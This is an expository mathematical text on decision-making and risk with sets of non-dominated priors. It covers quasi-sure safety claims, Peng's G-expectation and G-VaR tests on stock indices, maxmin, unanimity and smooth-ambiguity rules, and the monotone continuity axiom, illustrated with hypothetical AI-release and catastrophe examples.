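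Cohen objects that this approach excludes events that ordinary probability handles easily. He also cites a result by Jocelyne Bion-Nadal and Magali Kervarec that a dominating measure exists for quasi-continuous quantities. On the severity scale, for example, a continuous quantity that is zero except on a set of length zero is zero everywhere, so ordinary length is enough to distinguish every remaining nonzero quantity from zero. The approach therefore avoids the problem of non-dominated priors more than it solves it.

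Soner and colleagues keep the irregular quantities and restrict the priors instead. They start from a simple class of volatilities, such as those that follow a fixed schedule, and add volatilities that switch among countably many members of the class at times that may depend on the path so far. For these priors, an aggregator exists whenever the separate versions are consistent with one another. Most of the standard theory follows, including the existence of a best hedging strategy, which Denis and Martini's method does not provide.

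Some of the excluded priors are ordinary. Someone who thinks that volatility is a constant drawn uniformly between 10% and 20% has a prior that spreads over uncountably many schedules, so the restriction excludes it. Cohen adds that the method is tied to volatility. If we observe a process only at separate dates, nothing corresponds to the volatility process that Soner and colleagues use to index their priors.

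### Repairs that divide up the scenario space

Cohen generalises their idea to any scenario space. He assumes the *Hahn property*, which requires the set of priors to share its polar events and allowed random quantities with another set whose members are concentrated on regions that do not overlap. Because the two sets have the same polar events, the same claims hold quasi-surely under both. In the terms of *P-Sensitive Functions and Localizations* (2026), each set dominates the other, even if no single measure dominates either.

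Within one region, a single measure determines which events are polar, so the usual theory works. Cohen constructs the essential supremum region by region and joins the pieces, which also gives aggregators. For conditional expectations, he sets each prior's version to minus infinity outside that prior's region. In the example of the harm that is always zero, the point mass at x then contributes 0 at x and nothing elsewhere, so the worst case is 0. He also enlarges the collection of events to include every set to which all the priors can assign a probability. Under the point masses, this is every set of severities, so S becomes an event and has the bound it lacked before.

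Adding one prior can destroy this structure. The point masses on a square have the Hahn property, but Cohen shows that they lose it when we add the uniform prior. Every point still needs positive probability under some member of the replacement set. Since the regions do not overlap, each region can then hold only countably many points. Every set would then be an event, which is impossible because the uniform prior cannot assign a probability to every set. The same argument applies to the machine that shows a uniformly random number unless it jams, because each of its priors gives half its weight to the uniform distribution.

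For practical purposes, aggregation requires priors with supports. Liebrich and colleagues started from the property that every bounded family of quantities has a least upper bound, and asked what it requires of the priors. Their condition, which is weaker than Cohen's, is that some replacement set has the same polar events and each prior in it has a support, meaning a smallest region of its own, up to polar events. They show that nobody can use the standard axioms of mathematics to construct a set of priors that has the least-upper-bound property but fails this condition. Such an example would settle Banach's measure problem, which asks for a probability measure defined on all subsets of some set that gives each single point probability zero, and the standard axioms cannot prove that one exists.

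### A repair for decisions made in steps

In discrete time, there is a set of admissible priors for the next step after each history of prices, and a prior for the whole period combines one choice from each set. In *Arbitrage and duality*, Bruno Bouchard and Marcel Nutz instead solve the problem one step at a time and then join the solutions. This requires making a choice after each of uncountably many histories while keeping the result regular enough to have a probability.

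To find the histories after which at least one admissible prior gives a crash positive probability, we collect every pair of a history and such a prior, then keep only the histories. This last step is a *projection*, and it can turn a Borel set into one that is not Borel. *Analytic sets* are a larger class that includes the projections of its own members, and every prior can still assign them a probability. *Arbitrage and duality in nondominated discrete-time models* therefore assumes that the pairs of histories and admissible priors form an analytic set, and uses a selection theorem to choose a prior for each history.

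The drawback is that the complement of an analytic set may not be analytic. In the crash example, a quasi-sure claim is about the complement, the set of histories after which a crash is polar. *Robust No-Arbitrage under Projective Determinacy* (2025) reports this difficulty for the histories after which the next step offers no quasi-sure free profit. The functions in Bouchard and Nutz's framework can lose the regularity that the method relies on when they are restricted to those histories. That paper and *Projective functions* (2025) use a still larger class of sets that is closed under both projections and complements, but they assume projective determinacy, an axiom that does not follow from the standard ones.

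These technical difficulties do not arise with a short list of priors on a few categories of accident, so ordinary tools are enough. The distinction between polar events and merely unlikely ones still matters in that case.

### What a quasi-sure safety claim asserts

Suppose a developer claims that a system will quasi-surely cause no more than 1,000 deaths. This means that every prior in the set assigns a probability of exactly zero to more than 1,000 deaths. If the set consists of ten reviewers' priors, and nine assign zero but the tenth assigns one in a trillion, the claim is false.

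"The upper probability of more than 1,000 deaths is at most one in a million" is a weaker claim, and it is true for the same ten reviewers even though the quasi-sure claim is false. If the tenth reviewer's probability rises to 1/2, the weaker claim becomes false too. A quasi-sure claim implies the corresponding bound on upper probability, but no positive bound, however small, implies the quasi-sure claim.

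The strongest quasi-sure limit on harm is the smallest number m such that every prior assigns probability zero to harm above m. Burzoni and Maggis use this formula to measure the size of a random quantity. Carassus describes the same limit as the top of the *quasi-sure support*, the smallest closed set of values that has probability one under every prior. If nine reviewers rule out more than 100 deaths, and the tenth agrees except for giving a one-in-a-trillion chance to an accident that kills 8 million people, the limit is 8 million. It would still be 8 million if that chance were 1/2.

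Adding a prior can raise a quasi-sure limit on harm but never lower it. With enough priors, the limit becomes the worst harm in the scenario space, and a developer's claim about it then only describes which scenarios the analyst included. The limit is informative when all the priors share some constraint, such as a ceiling on volatility.

A bound on upper probability has a different weakness, which is that it does not limit expected harm. Denis and colleagues give an example with one prior for each positive whole number n. Under prior n, the harm is n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. The upper probability of a harm of at least one million is then one in a million. But under prior n, the harm of size n contributes n × 1/n = 1 to the expected harm, so harms of at least one million still contribute 1 to the worst-case expected harm, which is at most 2 in total. Raising the threshold to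 a billion or a trillion does not reduce that contribution.

These priors form a list, so they are dominated, and the set is weakly compact because the later priors approach prior 1. But they have no common limit on their tails. If the worst-case average of the squared harm is at most K, harms above m contribute at most K/m to the worst-case average harm, and this contribution falls to zero as m grows. In the example, prior n's average squared harm is about n, so no such K exists.

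## G-expectation: worst-case averages under unknown volatility

A bound on upper probability does not limit expected harm, so an analysis of expected harm has to use worst-case averages directly. The general form of a worst-case average is a *sublinear expectation*, which assigns a number E[X] to each random quantity X and obeys four axioms. Peng states them as follows.

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every scenario, then E[X] ≥ E[Y].
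- Constants: E[c] = c for every fixed number c.
- Sub-additivity: E[X + Y] ≤ E[X] + E[Y].
- Positive homogeneity: E[λX] = λE[X] for every λ ≥ 0.

An ordinary expected value obeys all four, with equality in the third. Peng gives the example of a box with 100 white, black and yellow balls. The owner reveals only that there are as many white balls as black ones, and between 20 and 25 of each, which leaves between 50 and 60 yellow balls. If a player loses $100 when the ball is yellow, her worst-case expected loss is $60. If she loses $100 when it is white or black, it is $50. With both bets she loses exactly $100, which is less than $60 + $50, because no single mix of balls is the worst for both bets.

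Every sublinear expectation has this form. Peng proves that there is always a family of ordinary (linear) expectations E_θ such that

E[X] = sup E_θ[X]

The proof considers all linear expectations that never exceed E. The value of X under each of them is at most E[X], and by the Hahn–Banach theorem it equals E[X] under at least one, which can depend on X. In general, these expectations come from measures that are guaranteed to obey the sum rule only for finitely many disjoint events. They come from countably additive priors if E[Xₙ] falls to zero whenever Xₙ decreases to zero in every scenario.

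The axioms do not determine which priors belong in the set. In *Distributional uncertainty of the financial time series measured by G-expectation*, Peng and Yang (2021) remark that each risk regulator may have a different set, and therefore a different sublinear expectation.

### Unknown drift and unknown volatility

Peng developed two theories with almost the same name, and some reference works describe the older one under the title "G-expectation". The older theory, with a lower-case g, dates from 1997. Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, describe it as a theory of uncertainty about the mean. It starts from a single reference prior, under which W is a Brownian motion (a continuous process whose changes are normally distributed and independent of the past). The *g-expectation* of a payoff X at time T is the starting value of Y in the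 equation

dY = −g(t, Y, Z) dt + Z dW, with Y = X at time T

Here Y is the value of the payoff at each earlier time, Z measures how strongly that value responds to W, and the function g determines how much to adjust that value for uncertainty. If g = κ|Z|, the g-expectation is the highest expected payoff over all priors that give W a drift between −κ and κ.

For example, suppose a process has volatility 1 and a drift between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability that it ends the year at or below −3 is 0.0062 under the lowest drift and 0.00023 under the highest. These probabilities differ by a factor of 27, but the priors are equivalent.

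The worst drift can change with the value of the process. In an example from *Optimal decision under ambiguity for diffusion processes* (2011), a decision-maker chooses when to stop a process. She receives 1 if she stops it at or below zero, and the value of the process if she stops it above zero. In one case, the worst drift pushes the process up when it is below a threshold and down when it is above, which keeps it away from both rewards.

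*G-expectation*, with a capital G, covers unknown volatility. Soner, Touzi and Zhang (2010), in *Martingale Representation Theorem for the G-expectation*, describe it as the highest expected value over all priors under which the process has no expected change and its quadratic variation grows at a rate between two bounds. Since different volatilities can give mutually singular priors, there is no reference prior to start from, so Peng started from an equation.

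### From a volatility range to an equation

Suppose a process has no drift and its volatility σ stays between a minimum sL and a maximum sH. Within that range, σ can change at any time, and the change can depend on the path so far.

Take a function f and a short step in which the process moves from x to x + d or x − d with equal probability. The average of f after the step exceeds f(x) by about ½d²f″(x), where f″ is the curvature of f. For f(x) = x², the excess is exactly d². A step that lasts for a time Δt at volatility σ has d² = σ²Δt, so the average changes at the rate ½σ²f″(x). The function G gives the highest such rate for a curvature a:

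G(a) = ½sH²a if a ≥ 0, and ½sL²a if a < 0

For example, if sL = 0.5 and sH = 1, then G(2) = 1 and G(−2) = −0.25. The rate is linear in σ², so its maximum is always reached at sL or sH.

Now let u(t, x) be the worst-case average of a payoff φ when the process is at x and a time t remains. Applying the one-step argument at every moment gives the *nonlinear heat equation*:

∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²), with u(0, x) = φ(x)

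If sL = sH, this is the ordinary heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Otherwise, heat spreads at a faster rate where the temperature profile curves upward and a slower rate where it curves downward. The value u(1, 0) is the worst-case average of φ for a process that starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time. The *G-normal distribution* is the rule that assigns this worst-case average to each payoff φ. If a payoff depends on the process's values at several dates, one solves the equation backward from the last date, using the solution for each interval as the payoff for the interval before it.

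*Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes this on a grid with spacing h. In each time step, the process moves up or down one grid point, each with probability σ²Δt/(2h²), or stays where it is. Working backward from the payoff, the method sets the volatility σ to sH at grid points where the values curve upward and to sL where they curve downward. A second pass, forward in time, uses these volatilities to find the probability of each final position.

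### Convex payoffs, concave payoffs and the rest

A payoff is *convex* if its graph curves upward everywhere and *concave* if it curves downward everywhere. The nonlinear heat equation preserves both properties. For a convex payoff, the curvature of u therefore never becomes negative, so the worst case is constant volatility sH. For a concave payoff, the worst case is constant volatility sL. In both cases, the worst-case average is an ordinary average under a normal distribution.

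The loss X² is convex, and its worst-case average is sH². A loss equal to the distance by which the process ends below −3 is also convex. With sH = 1, its worst-case average is 0.00038, whatever the value of sL. Now suppose someone owes the amount X but never has to pay more than 1, and receives money if X is negative. Her loss is concave. Greater fluctuations increase what she may receive but not the most she may pay, so her worst case is the lowest volatility.

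Peng suggests that such cases explain why traders and risk officers can use normal distributions that do not fit their data. With well-chosen parameters, a normal distribution often gives the correct worst case. He adds that the practice is very risky for people who do not understand why it works.

For payoffs that are neither convex nor concave, the worst-case average can exceed the average under every constant volatility. *Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio with Distributional Uncertainty and Signal Variety* (2026), which applies the theory to detecting radio signals, therefore warns against reading the G-normal distribution as a normal distribution with an unknown variance. In an example of Peng's, X and Y are the changes in a process over two successive periods, and the payoff is XY². Its average is zero under any constant volatility. If the volatility in the second period is instead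 at its upper bound sH after a rise and its lower bound sL after a fall, the average is (sH² − sL²) times the average of the positive part of X. With sL = 0.5 and sH = 1, the worst-case average is 0.30.

Peng calls Y independent from X if learning X does not change the set of priors for Y, though the choice of a prior from that set may still depend on X. Y can therefore be independent from X without X being independent from Y, so the order of the periods matters. If X is independent from Y instead, the worst-case average of XY² is zero.

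Peng's robust central limit theorem gives a reason to expect the G-normal distribution in practice. If a sequence of shocks has mean zero and variances between sL² and sH², and each shock is independent from the earlier ones in this sense, then the sum of the first n shocks, divided by √n, approaches the G-normal distribution as n grows. The individual shocks need not be normal, and their distribution may change from one to the next.

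### The tail formula

The payoff that equals 1 if X ≤ x and 0 otherwise is neither convex nor concave. Its worst-case average is the upper probability of X ≤ x, and Peng and colleagues give an exact formula for it. When x ≤ 0,

upper probability of X ≤ x = 2sH/(sH + sL) × Φ(x/sH)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Suppose sH = 1 and x = −3. The worst constant volatility is 1, which gives a probability of 0.00135. The formula gives an upper probability of 0.0018 if sL = 0.5 and 0.00245 if sL = 0.1. Lowering sL thus raises the upper probability of an extreme fall, although a constant low volatility makes such a fall much less likely.

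The excess comes from volatility that switches along the path. In a two-round game, a counter starts at 0, and in each round it either stays put or moves one place up or down on a coin toss. The player loses if it ends at −1 or below. If the counter moves in both rounds, it ends at −2, 0 or 2, and the player loses with probability 1/4. If it never moves, the player cannot lose. But if it moves in the first round and stays put in the second whenever it has fallen, the player loses with probability 1/2, because the counter cannot recover from a fall.

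In continuous time, the worst volatility is sH while the process is above −3 and sL while it is below. The upper probability is the probability that the path touches −3 times the probability that it ends below −3, given that it has touched. At constant volatility, a path that touches −3 is equally likely to end above or below it, so the probability of touching is twice the probability of ending below, or 2 × 0.00135 = 0.0027. Switching doesn't change the probability of touching, because the volatility is still 1 until the path reaches −3. But the process now moves more slowly below −3 than above it, so it spends more time below, and the probability of ending there, given that it has touched, rises from 1/2 to sH/(sH + sL).

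| Volatility below −3 (1 above it) | Probability of touching −3 | Probability of then ending below −3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 1/2 | 0.00135 |
| 0.5 | 0.0027 | 2/3 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 10/11 | 0.00245 |

A market has no obvious reason to become less volatile at exactly the level the analyst asks about, but a person who controls the volatility may have one. A fund manager who earns a bonus for beating a target can take large risks until the fund is above the target and small ones afterwards. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Epstein and Zhang, 2021) studies a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with the same average payout but different variances. She dislikes risk when she is ahead of a reference point and seeks it when she is behind. Over a long horizon, her best strategy is to play the machine with the highest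 variance while she is behind and the one with the lowest variance while she is ahead. If the reference point is zero, the probability that she is ahead late in the game approaches sH/(sH + sL), the same fraction as in the table. Her set of probability measures comes from the strategies open to her, not from doubt about her model.

The multiplier 2sH/(sH + sL) never exceeds 2, so switching can at most double the probability. An analyst who gets sH wrong makes a much larger error than one who ignores switching. At a constant volatility of 0.5, the probability of a final value at or below −3 is about one in a billion, 1.4 million times smaller than at volatility 1.

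### Each question has its own worst case

The worst-case volatility for a fall below −3 switches at −3, while for a fall below −4 it switches at −4. Pei and colleagues use the term *responsive distribution* for the prior that attains the worst case for a given payoff. They argue that sampling from a G-normal variable makes sense only after someone has chosen the payoff.

If we compute the upper probability of X ≤ x for every x, the results form a distribution function. This distribution is not in the set of priors, because with sL = 0.5 and sH = 1 its mean is −0.40, whereas every prior in the set has mean zero. Someone who used it as a single pessimistic prior would get the correct worst-case probability for every threshold but the wrong average for X.

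### Tests on stock indices

Peng and colleagues used the tail formula to forecast *value-at-risk*, a standard measure in banking. Tomorrow's 1% value-at-risk is the loss that an investment should have a 1% probability of exceeding. Their version, *G-VaR*, is the loss for which the upper probability of exceeding it is 1%. With sL = 0.5 and sH = 1, G-VaR is 2.43, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution with volatility 1.

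They tested it on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite Index from 1971 to 2001 and the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2018. For each forecast, they took the previous 1,000, 500 or 250 trading days and computed the variance of returns in every shorter window within that period. The largest and smallest of these variances served as sH² and sL². They compared G-VaR with three versions of a common model, GARCH, in which volatility changes over time according to a fixed rule. One version used normal shocks, another used skewed shocks with heavier tails, and a third also modelled the extremes separately. These are the results for 1% value-at-risk with 1,000 days of history:

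| Method | NASDAQ: days with a larger loss | NASDAQ: average forecast loss | S&P 500: days with a larger loss | S&P 500: average forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal shocks | 2.23% | 2.05% | 2.42% | 2.23% |
| GARCH, skewed shocks | 1.20% | 2.57% | 1.32% | 2.61% |
| GARCH, skewed shocks and separate extremes | 0.97% | 2.70% | 1.21% | 2.70% |
| G-VaR | 0.99% | 2.78% | 1.07% | 4.40% |

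G-VaR depends on the length of the shorter window, and Peng and colleagues chose that length so that the share of days with losses larger than G-VaR would match the target. For the S&P 500 with 1,000 days of history, they used 90 days for a 0.3% target, 250 days for 1% and 1,000 days for 5%. They call the superiority of G-VaR "truly astonishing", but the test period included the data they had used to choose the window, so the close match is largely a result of the tuning. For the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares, they found no suitable window.

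On the S&P 500, G-VaR's average loss forecast was 63% larger than that of the best GARCH version, yet losses exceeded G-VaR's forecasts nearly as often as they exceeded GARCH's. This suggests that G-VaR's forecasts were too high on calm days and too low on turbulent ones. Peng and Yang later confirmed a problem with timing when they found that the days on which S&P 500 losses exceeded the original G-VaR were not independent of one another, and that the method could not follow local changes in the market.

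Their revised version uses much shorter windows and forecasts sL and sH from their own recent values. Losses then exceeded the forecast on 1.1% of days, against a target of 1%. The average forecast loss was 3.02%, and the violations passed the test of independence. They report similar performance on the NASDAQ and the CSI 300. However, they again chose different windows for different targets. In the year to July 2020, which included the pandemic stock market crash, losses exceeded the 5% value-at-risk on 6.8% of days. With only 250 days, that is still compatible with the target.

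These tests say little about rarer events. The smallest target was 0.3%, for which 3,550 daily forecasts should produce about 11 violations.

### Other tail risks

Switching between regimes can also raise risk outside finance. Suppose that a disaster happens only if safeguard A fails in the first half of the year and safeguard B fails in the second, and that the failures are independent once the regimes are fixed. Under one regime, A fails in any half-year with probability 1/10 and B with probability 1/1,000. Under another, these probabilities are swapped. If either regime lasts all year, the disaster has probability 1/10,000. If the first regime gives way to the second at mid-year, the probability is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, which a reviewer who checks each regime separately would miss. The switch multiplies the probability by 100, so the factor-of-two limit for the G-normal tail does not hold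 in general.

The theory also makes assumptions that may not hold for catastrophes. It assumes continuous paths, so a process cannot reach −3 without passing through −1 and −2, whereas an accident can happen in a single jump. It also puts a ceiling on volatility, which keeps the tail thin. Even if volatility switches in the worst possible way, the upper probability of a fall of ten times sH is at most 1.5 × 10⁻²³, which is far too optimistic if the real tail is heavy.

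Mathematicians have extended the theory to jumps. *A universal robust limit theorem for nonlinear Lévy processes under sublinear expectation* (2022) proves a counterpart of Peng's central limit theorem in which the limit can be a process with jumps. Besides a range for volatility, the analyst then has to specify a set of possible jump sizes and frequencies. For catastrophes, the difficulty becomes choosing this set, since it determines how likely the largest jumps can be.

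Continuous paths also give a trader time to react. Soner and colleagues show that, for a broad class of payoffs, a trader who starts with the G-expectation of a payoff can trade to cover it quasi-surely. If the actual volatility differs from the worst one, she is left with a surplus. In finance, the worst-case average is therefore enough money to remove the risk, but it is only an average for a catastrophe that nobody can trade against.

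The theory also requires a measurable volatility, and we have no record of catastrophes comparable to price data. Even with prices, under the theory's assumptions, the highest and lowest past variances tend to lie inside the true range, so a range estimated from them is more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

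## Decision rules for sets of priors, and the axiom that excludes non-dominated sets

A worst-case average determines a choice only for someone who has decided to judge options by their worst case. Economists have proposed other rules for choosing with a set of priors, and the rules differ most in how they treat events that have probability zero under some priors but not others.

Suppose a developer can release a system or withhold it. Withholding it yields a utility of 0. Releasing it yields 5, minus 1,000 if a particular failure occurs. Prior A gives the failure probability zero and prior B gives it 1/100, so the expected utility of release is 5 under A and 5 − 10 = −5 under B. In a second choice, a developer who has to release the system can add a safeguard that halves the harm from this failure but lowers utility by 1 whether or not the failure occurs. In a third, a bystander with nothing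 at stake can accept a free ticket that pays 100 if the failure occurs.

| Choice | Expected utilities under A | Expected utilities under B | Maxmin | Unanimity | Smooth ambiguity, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 5 or 0 | −5 or 0 | Withhold | No ranking | Withhold |
| Release with or without the safeguard | 4 or 5 | −1 or −5 | Buy it | No ranking | Buy it |
| Free ticket or nothing | 0 or 0 | 1 or 0 | Indifferent | Take it | Take it |

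### Three rules

The *maxmin rule* of Gilboa and Schmeidler gives an option X the value

V(X) = min E_P[u(X)]

where u is the utility of the outcome and the minimum runs over the priors P in the set. If we count harm as negative utility, V(X) is minus the worst-case expected harm. A release is worth −5, so the developer withholds.

A maxmin chooser treats the failure differently depending on whether it would hurt or help her. The developer who has to release would pay any price below 5 for the safeguard, as if B were her only prior, while the bystander sees no value in the ticket, as if A were his only prior. *Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty* (Burzoni, Riedel and Soner, 2017) gives the example of an option that pays 1 if the measured variance of a price falls in a certain interval. Some volatilities in the band give that event probability zero, so a maxmin investor who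 admits the whole band does not prefer the option to nothing, even when it is free.

Under Truman Bewley's *unanimity rule*, X is at least as good as Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y under every prior in the set (Alon and Lehrer 2012, *Subjective multi-prior probability*). Bewley derived the rule by keeping the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, which requires that a person can rank any two options. In 1962, Robert Aumann had already called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

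Under this rule, a single prior that assigns the failure zero probability is enough to prevent a preference for any safeguard with a positive price. The free ticket is acceptable because it is no worse than nothing under A and better under B. When the rule gives no ranking, the developer must still act. Bewley suggested inertia, which means keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. The decision then depends on whether release or withholding counts as the status quo. Burzoni and colleagues recall another suggestion, from Gilboa and coauthors, in which unanimity gives the comparisons that everyone can accept and an individual uses maxmin to complete the ranking.

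The *smooth ambiguity* rule of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) assigns a weight to each prior, computes the expected utility under each, applies a function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average. If φ is concave, the rule penalises options whose expected utility varies a lot from prior to prior. For the options in the table, φ(x) = −e^(−x/5) gives withholding a score of −1 and a release a score of −0.37 under A and −2.72 under B. The developer therefore releases if the weight on B is below about 0.27. If φ were linear, the cutoff would be 0.5.

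Under smooth ambiguity, an event is irrelevant if the priors that give it positive probability have a total weight of zero. Burzoni and colleagues show that the null events are therefore those of one averaged prior, so a single measure determines what counts as impossible even when the set of priors is non-dominated. With two priors, the average still gives the failure positive probability as long as B has some weight. But an average over uncountably many priors can give zero probability to events that individual priors consider possible, as the uniform mixture of coins did. For example, uniform weights on the constant volatilities between 10% and 20% make every exact volatility a null event.

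### Monotone continuity

C. Villegas in 1964 and Kenneth Arrow a few years later introduced an axiom called *monotone continuity*. It concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no scenario common to all of them. Suppose someone prefers option a to option b. Changing a to produce some terrible outcome c whenever the nth event occurs must still leave it better than b for large enough n. Likewise, changing b to produce a wonderful outcome on a late enough event must not make it better than a. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, quotes Arrow's justification that an event far along such a sequence is small "by any reasonable standards".

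For someone with a single prior and bounded utilities, the axiom amounts to *countable additivity*, the sum rule for infinite sequences of events. Changing an option on the nth event alters the option's expected utility by at most the event's probability times the gap between the best and worst utilities, and under a countably additive prior that probability falls to zero as n grows. Economists still use the axiom to obtain countable additivity. For example, Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, combines it with other axioms to derive a unique countably additive prior from judgements about which of two events is more likely.

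The axiom fails for a maxmin chooser whose priors are the point masses on severities above 0 and up to 1. Suppose a pays 1 for certain, b pays 0, and c is a loss of 100, and a is then changed to yield c whenever severity is at most 1/n. The upper probability of that event is 1 however large n is, so the chooser values the changed option at −100 and prefers b.

The same happens with only the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which form a dominated set. It also happens with another dominated set, in which the k-th prior gives probability 1/1,000 to an accident with exactly k deaths. If c is a loss of 10,000 when there are more than m deaths, the changed option is worth about −9 for every m. Finite lists of countably additive priors always satisfy the axiom, because if finitely many probabilities each fall to zero, the highest of them also falls to zero.

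### Why the axiom forces a dominating measure

*Monotone continuous multiple priors* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2005) proves that, under the maxmin rule, monotone continuity holds exactly when the priors are countably additive and form a weakly compact set. *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility* (Amarante and Filiz, 2004) cites a lemma from that work showing that one prior in such a set dominates all the others.

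Let a give utility 1 for certain, b give 1 − ε for certain, and c give 0. If we replace a with c on the nth event of a sequence that shrinks to the empty set, the lowest expected utility becomes 1 minus that event's upper probability. For every ε above zero, the axiom requires this value to exceed 1 − ε once n is large enough, so upper probabilities must fall to zero along every such sequence.

Now suppose that for some ε, say 1/10, no finite group of priors controls the rest. This means that for any finite group, some event is as unlikely as we like under every member but has probability at least 1/10 under another prior in the set. We start with a prior P₁ and choose an event A₁ with probability below 1/2 under P₁ and at least 1/10 under some P₂. We then choose A₂ with probability below 1/4 under both P₁ and P₂ and at least 1/10 under some P₃, and continue, halving the upper bound each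 time.

Let Bₙ be the event that at least one of Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁, Aₙ₊₂, … occurs. These events shrink as n grows, and their probabilities fall to zero under each prior on the list because the bounds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … have a finite sum. The intersection of all the Bₙ is therefore null under every prior on the list. Removing it from each Bₙ leaves events that shrink to the empty set. But the nth of these events has probability at least 1/10 under Pₙ₊₁, so the upper probabilities never fall below 1/10, which contradicts the first step.

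So for every ε > 0, there is a finite group of priors in the set such that any event null under the whole group has probability below ε under every prior in the set. We collect such groups for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on into one list, and take a mixture that dominates every prior in the list. An event that is null under the mixture is null under every group, so its probability under any prior in the set is below 1/2, below 1/3, and so on. That probability must therefore be zero, so the mixture dominates the set.

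This result also holds under some decision rules that do not judge options only by their worst case. Amarante (2003), in *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors*, reports that a dominating measure exists for choosers who rank options by a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, if they satisfy monotone continuity and a further axiom that rules out indivisible lumps of probability. The argument above also works for the unanimity rule, because the changed option can beat b only if every prior gives the nth event a probability of at most ε.

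Anyone who applies the maxmin rule to a non-dominated set must therefore violate monotone continuity. Epstein and Ji apply it to such sets in their model of ambiguous volatility. Suppose volatility is constant and lies between 10% and 20%, and consider the event that quadratic variation over a year exceeds 0.01 by less than 1/n. No path belongs to this event for every n, but for each n, some volatility slightly above 10% gives the event probability one. A maxmin investor would therefore reject a bet that loses $100 on this event and pays $1 otherwise, however large n is.

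### Two meanings of "weakly compact"

Denis and colleagues also work with weakly compact sets of priors, but their sets need not be dominated. The two results are consistent because "weakly compact" has two meanings.

The meanings differ in when a sequence of priors counts as converging. In the theorem of Chateauneuf and colleagues, the average of every bounded measurable function has to converge. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, uses the same definition and notes that it is equivalent to requiring the probability of every event to converge. In the work on G-expectation, only the averages of bounded continuous functions have to converge, which is much easier to satisfy.

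The set of point masses on all severities from 0 to 1, including 0, is non-dominated. It is compact in the sense used for G-expectation but not in the sense that the theorem requires. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converge to the point mass at 0 when tested on continuous functions, because a continuous function's value at 1/n approaches its value at 0. But the event "severity is exactly 0" has probability 0 under each of them and probability 1 under the point mass at 0. No subsequence converges on every event either, because the event made up of every other term in the subsequence has a probability that alternates between 0 and 1.

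In a paper on G-expectation, "weakly compact" therefore does not imply that a dominating measure exists. Compactness tested on continuous functions keeps upper probability continuous along shrinking closed events, so a maxmin chooser with bounded utilities still satisfies the axiom for changes on such events. This does not cover the trader's event above, a quadratic variation just over 0.01, because that event is not closed in the space of paths.

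### When all the priors must agree about null events

Monotone continuity allows priors to disagree to some extent about what is possible. The developer's two priors satisfy it, although the failure has probability zero under only one of them. Epstein and Marinacci (2007), in *Mutual Absolute Continuity of Multiple Priors*, ask what behaviour would show that a maxmin chooser's priors are all equivalent.

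Their condition adapts one that David Kreps proposed in 1979 for people who value keeping their options open. Suppose a person is indifferent between an option and a version of it that is better in some scenarios. She must then remain indifferent between the two after we raise each one to the level of a third option in every scenario where it is worse than that option, whatever the third option is.

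The free ticket shows why this works. The bystander is indifferent between nothing and 100 if the system fails. Suppose the third option pays 100 if the system does *not* fail. When each of the first two options is raised to at least that payoff in every state, "nothing" becomes 100 if there is no failure, which has a lowest expected value of 99, and the ticket becomes 100 for certain. The bystander prefers the certain 100, so he violates the condition. Any maxmin chooser will also violate it if some event is null under one of her priors and not under another. If the priors are equivalent, an improvement that adds nothing to the worst case must be confined to an event that is null under all of them, so it can never affect her choice.

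The condition is hard to defend where safety is at stake. Suppose the probability that an untested shutdown mechanism works is zero under some priors and 0.9 under others. A maxmin developer assigns no value to a bet that it works. Under the condition, she would then have to treat its working as impossible and a bet on its failure as a sure win. But a developer can reasonably refuse to rely on a mechanism without being certain that it fails, and safety cases likewise put the burden of proof on her.

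Someone could reply that nobody means an exact zero. If we replace it with one in a trillion, the two priors become equivalent and the condition holds. The bet on the mechanism is then worth slightly more than nothing, and hardly any decision changes. For a finite list of priors, the condition is therefore easy to satisfy and has little effect. It is much more restrictive for uncountable sets, because any set of equivalent priors is dominated by each of its members, so no such adjustment can satisfy the condition and keep the set non-dominated.

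### Does monotone continuity make sense for catastrophes?

Arrow tested his axiom, monotone continuity, on a hard case. If someone prefers a cent to nothing, the axiom implies that she must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough risk of death. Arrow conceded that this may sound outrageous at first, and suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars.

Chichilnisky thinks the first reaction was right. She shows that a ranking satisfies monotone continuity exactly when it is insensitive to rare events, meaning that for any two options, changing their outcomes on events of small enough probability does not reverse the ranking. She thinks this conflicts with how people respond to catastrophes, so she replaces the axiom with one that requires some sensitivity to rare events. Under her axiom, a person may refuse any risk of death, however small, for a cent, but accept a small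 risk for a billion dollars or for a medicine that could cure an otherwise incurable cancer.

The rankings that satisfy Chichilnisky's axioms add two terms, an ordinary expected utility with weight λ and a term with weight 1 − λ that depends only on the extremes. If the scenarios are points on an endless line and an option's utility settles down to a limit far along it, the second term can be that limit. With λ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 in every scenario beyond some point, and only there, lowers an option's value by at least 10, however distant the point. The second term comes from a measure that gives zero to every bounded stretch of the line and one to the whole line, so it is not countably additive. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have limits of the same kind. Chichilnisky notes that extending such a measure to all options requires the axiom of choice, so nobody can write the extension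 out explicitly.

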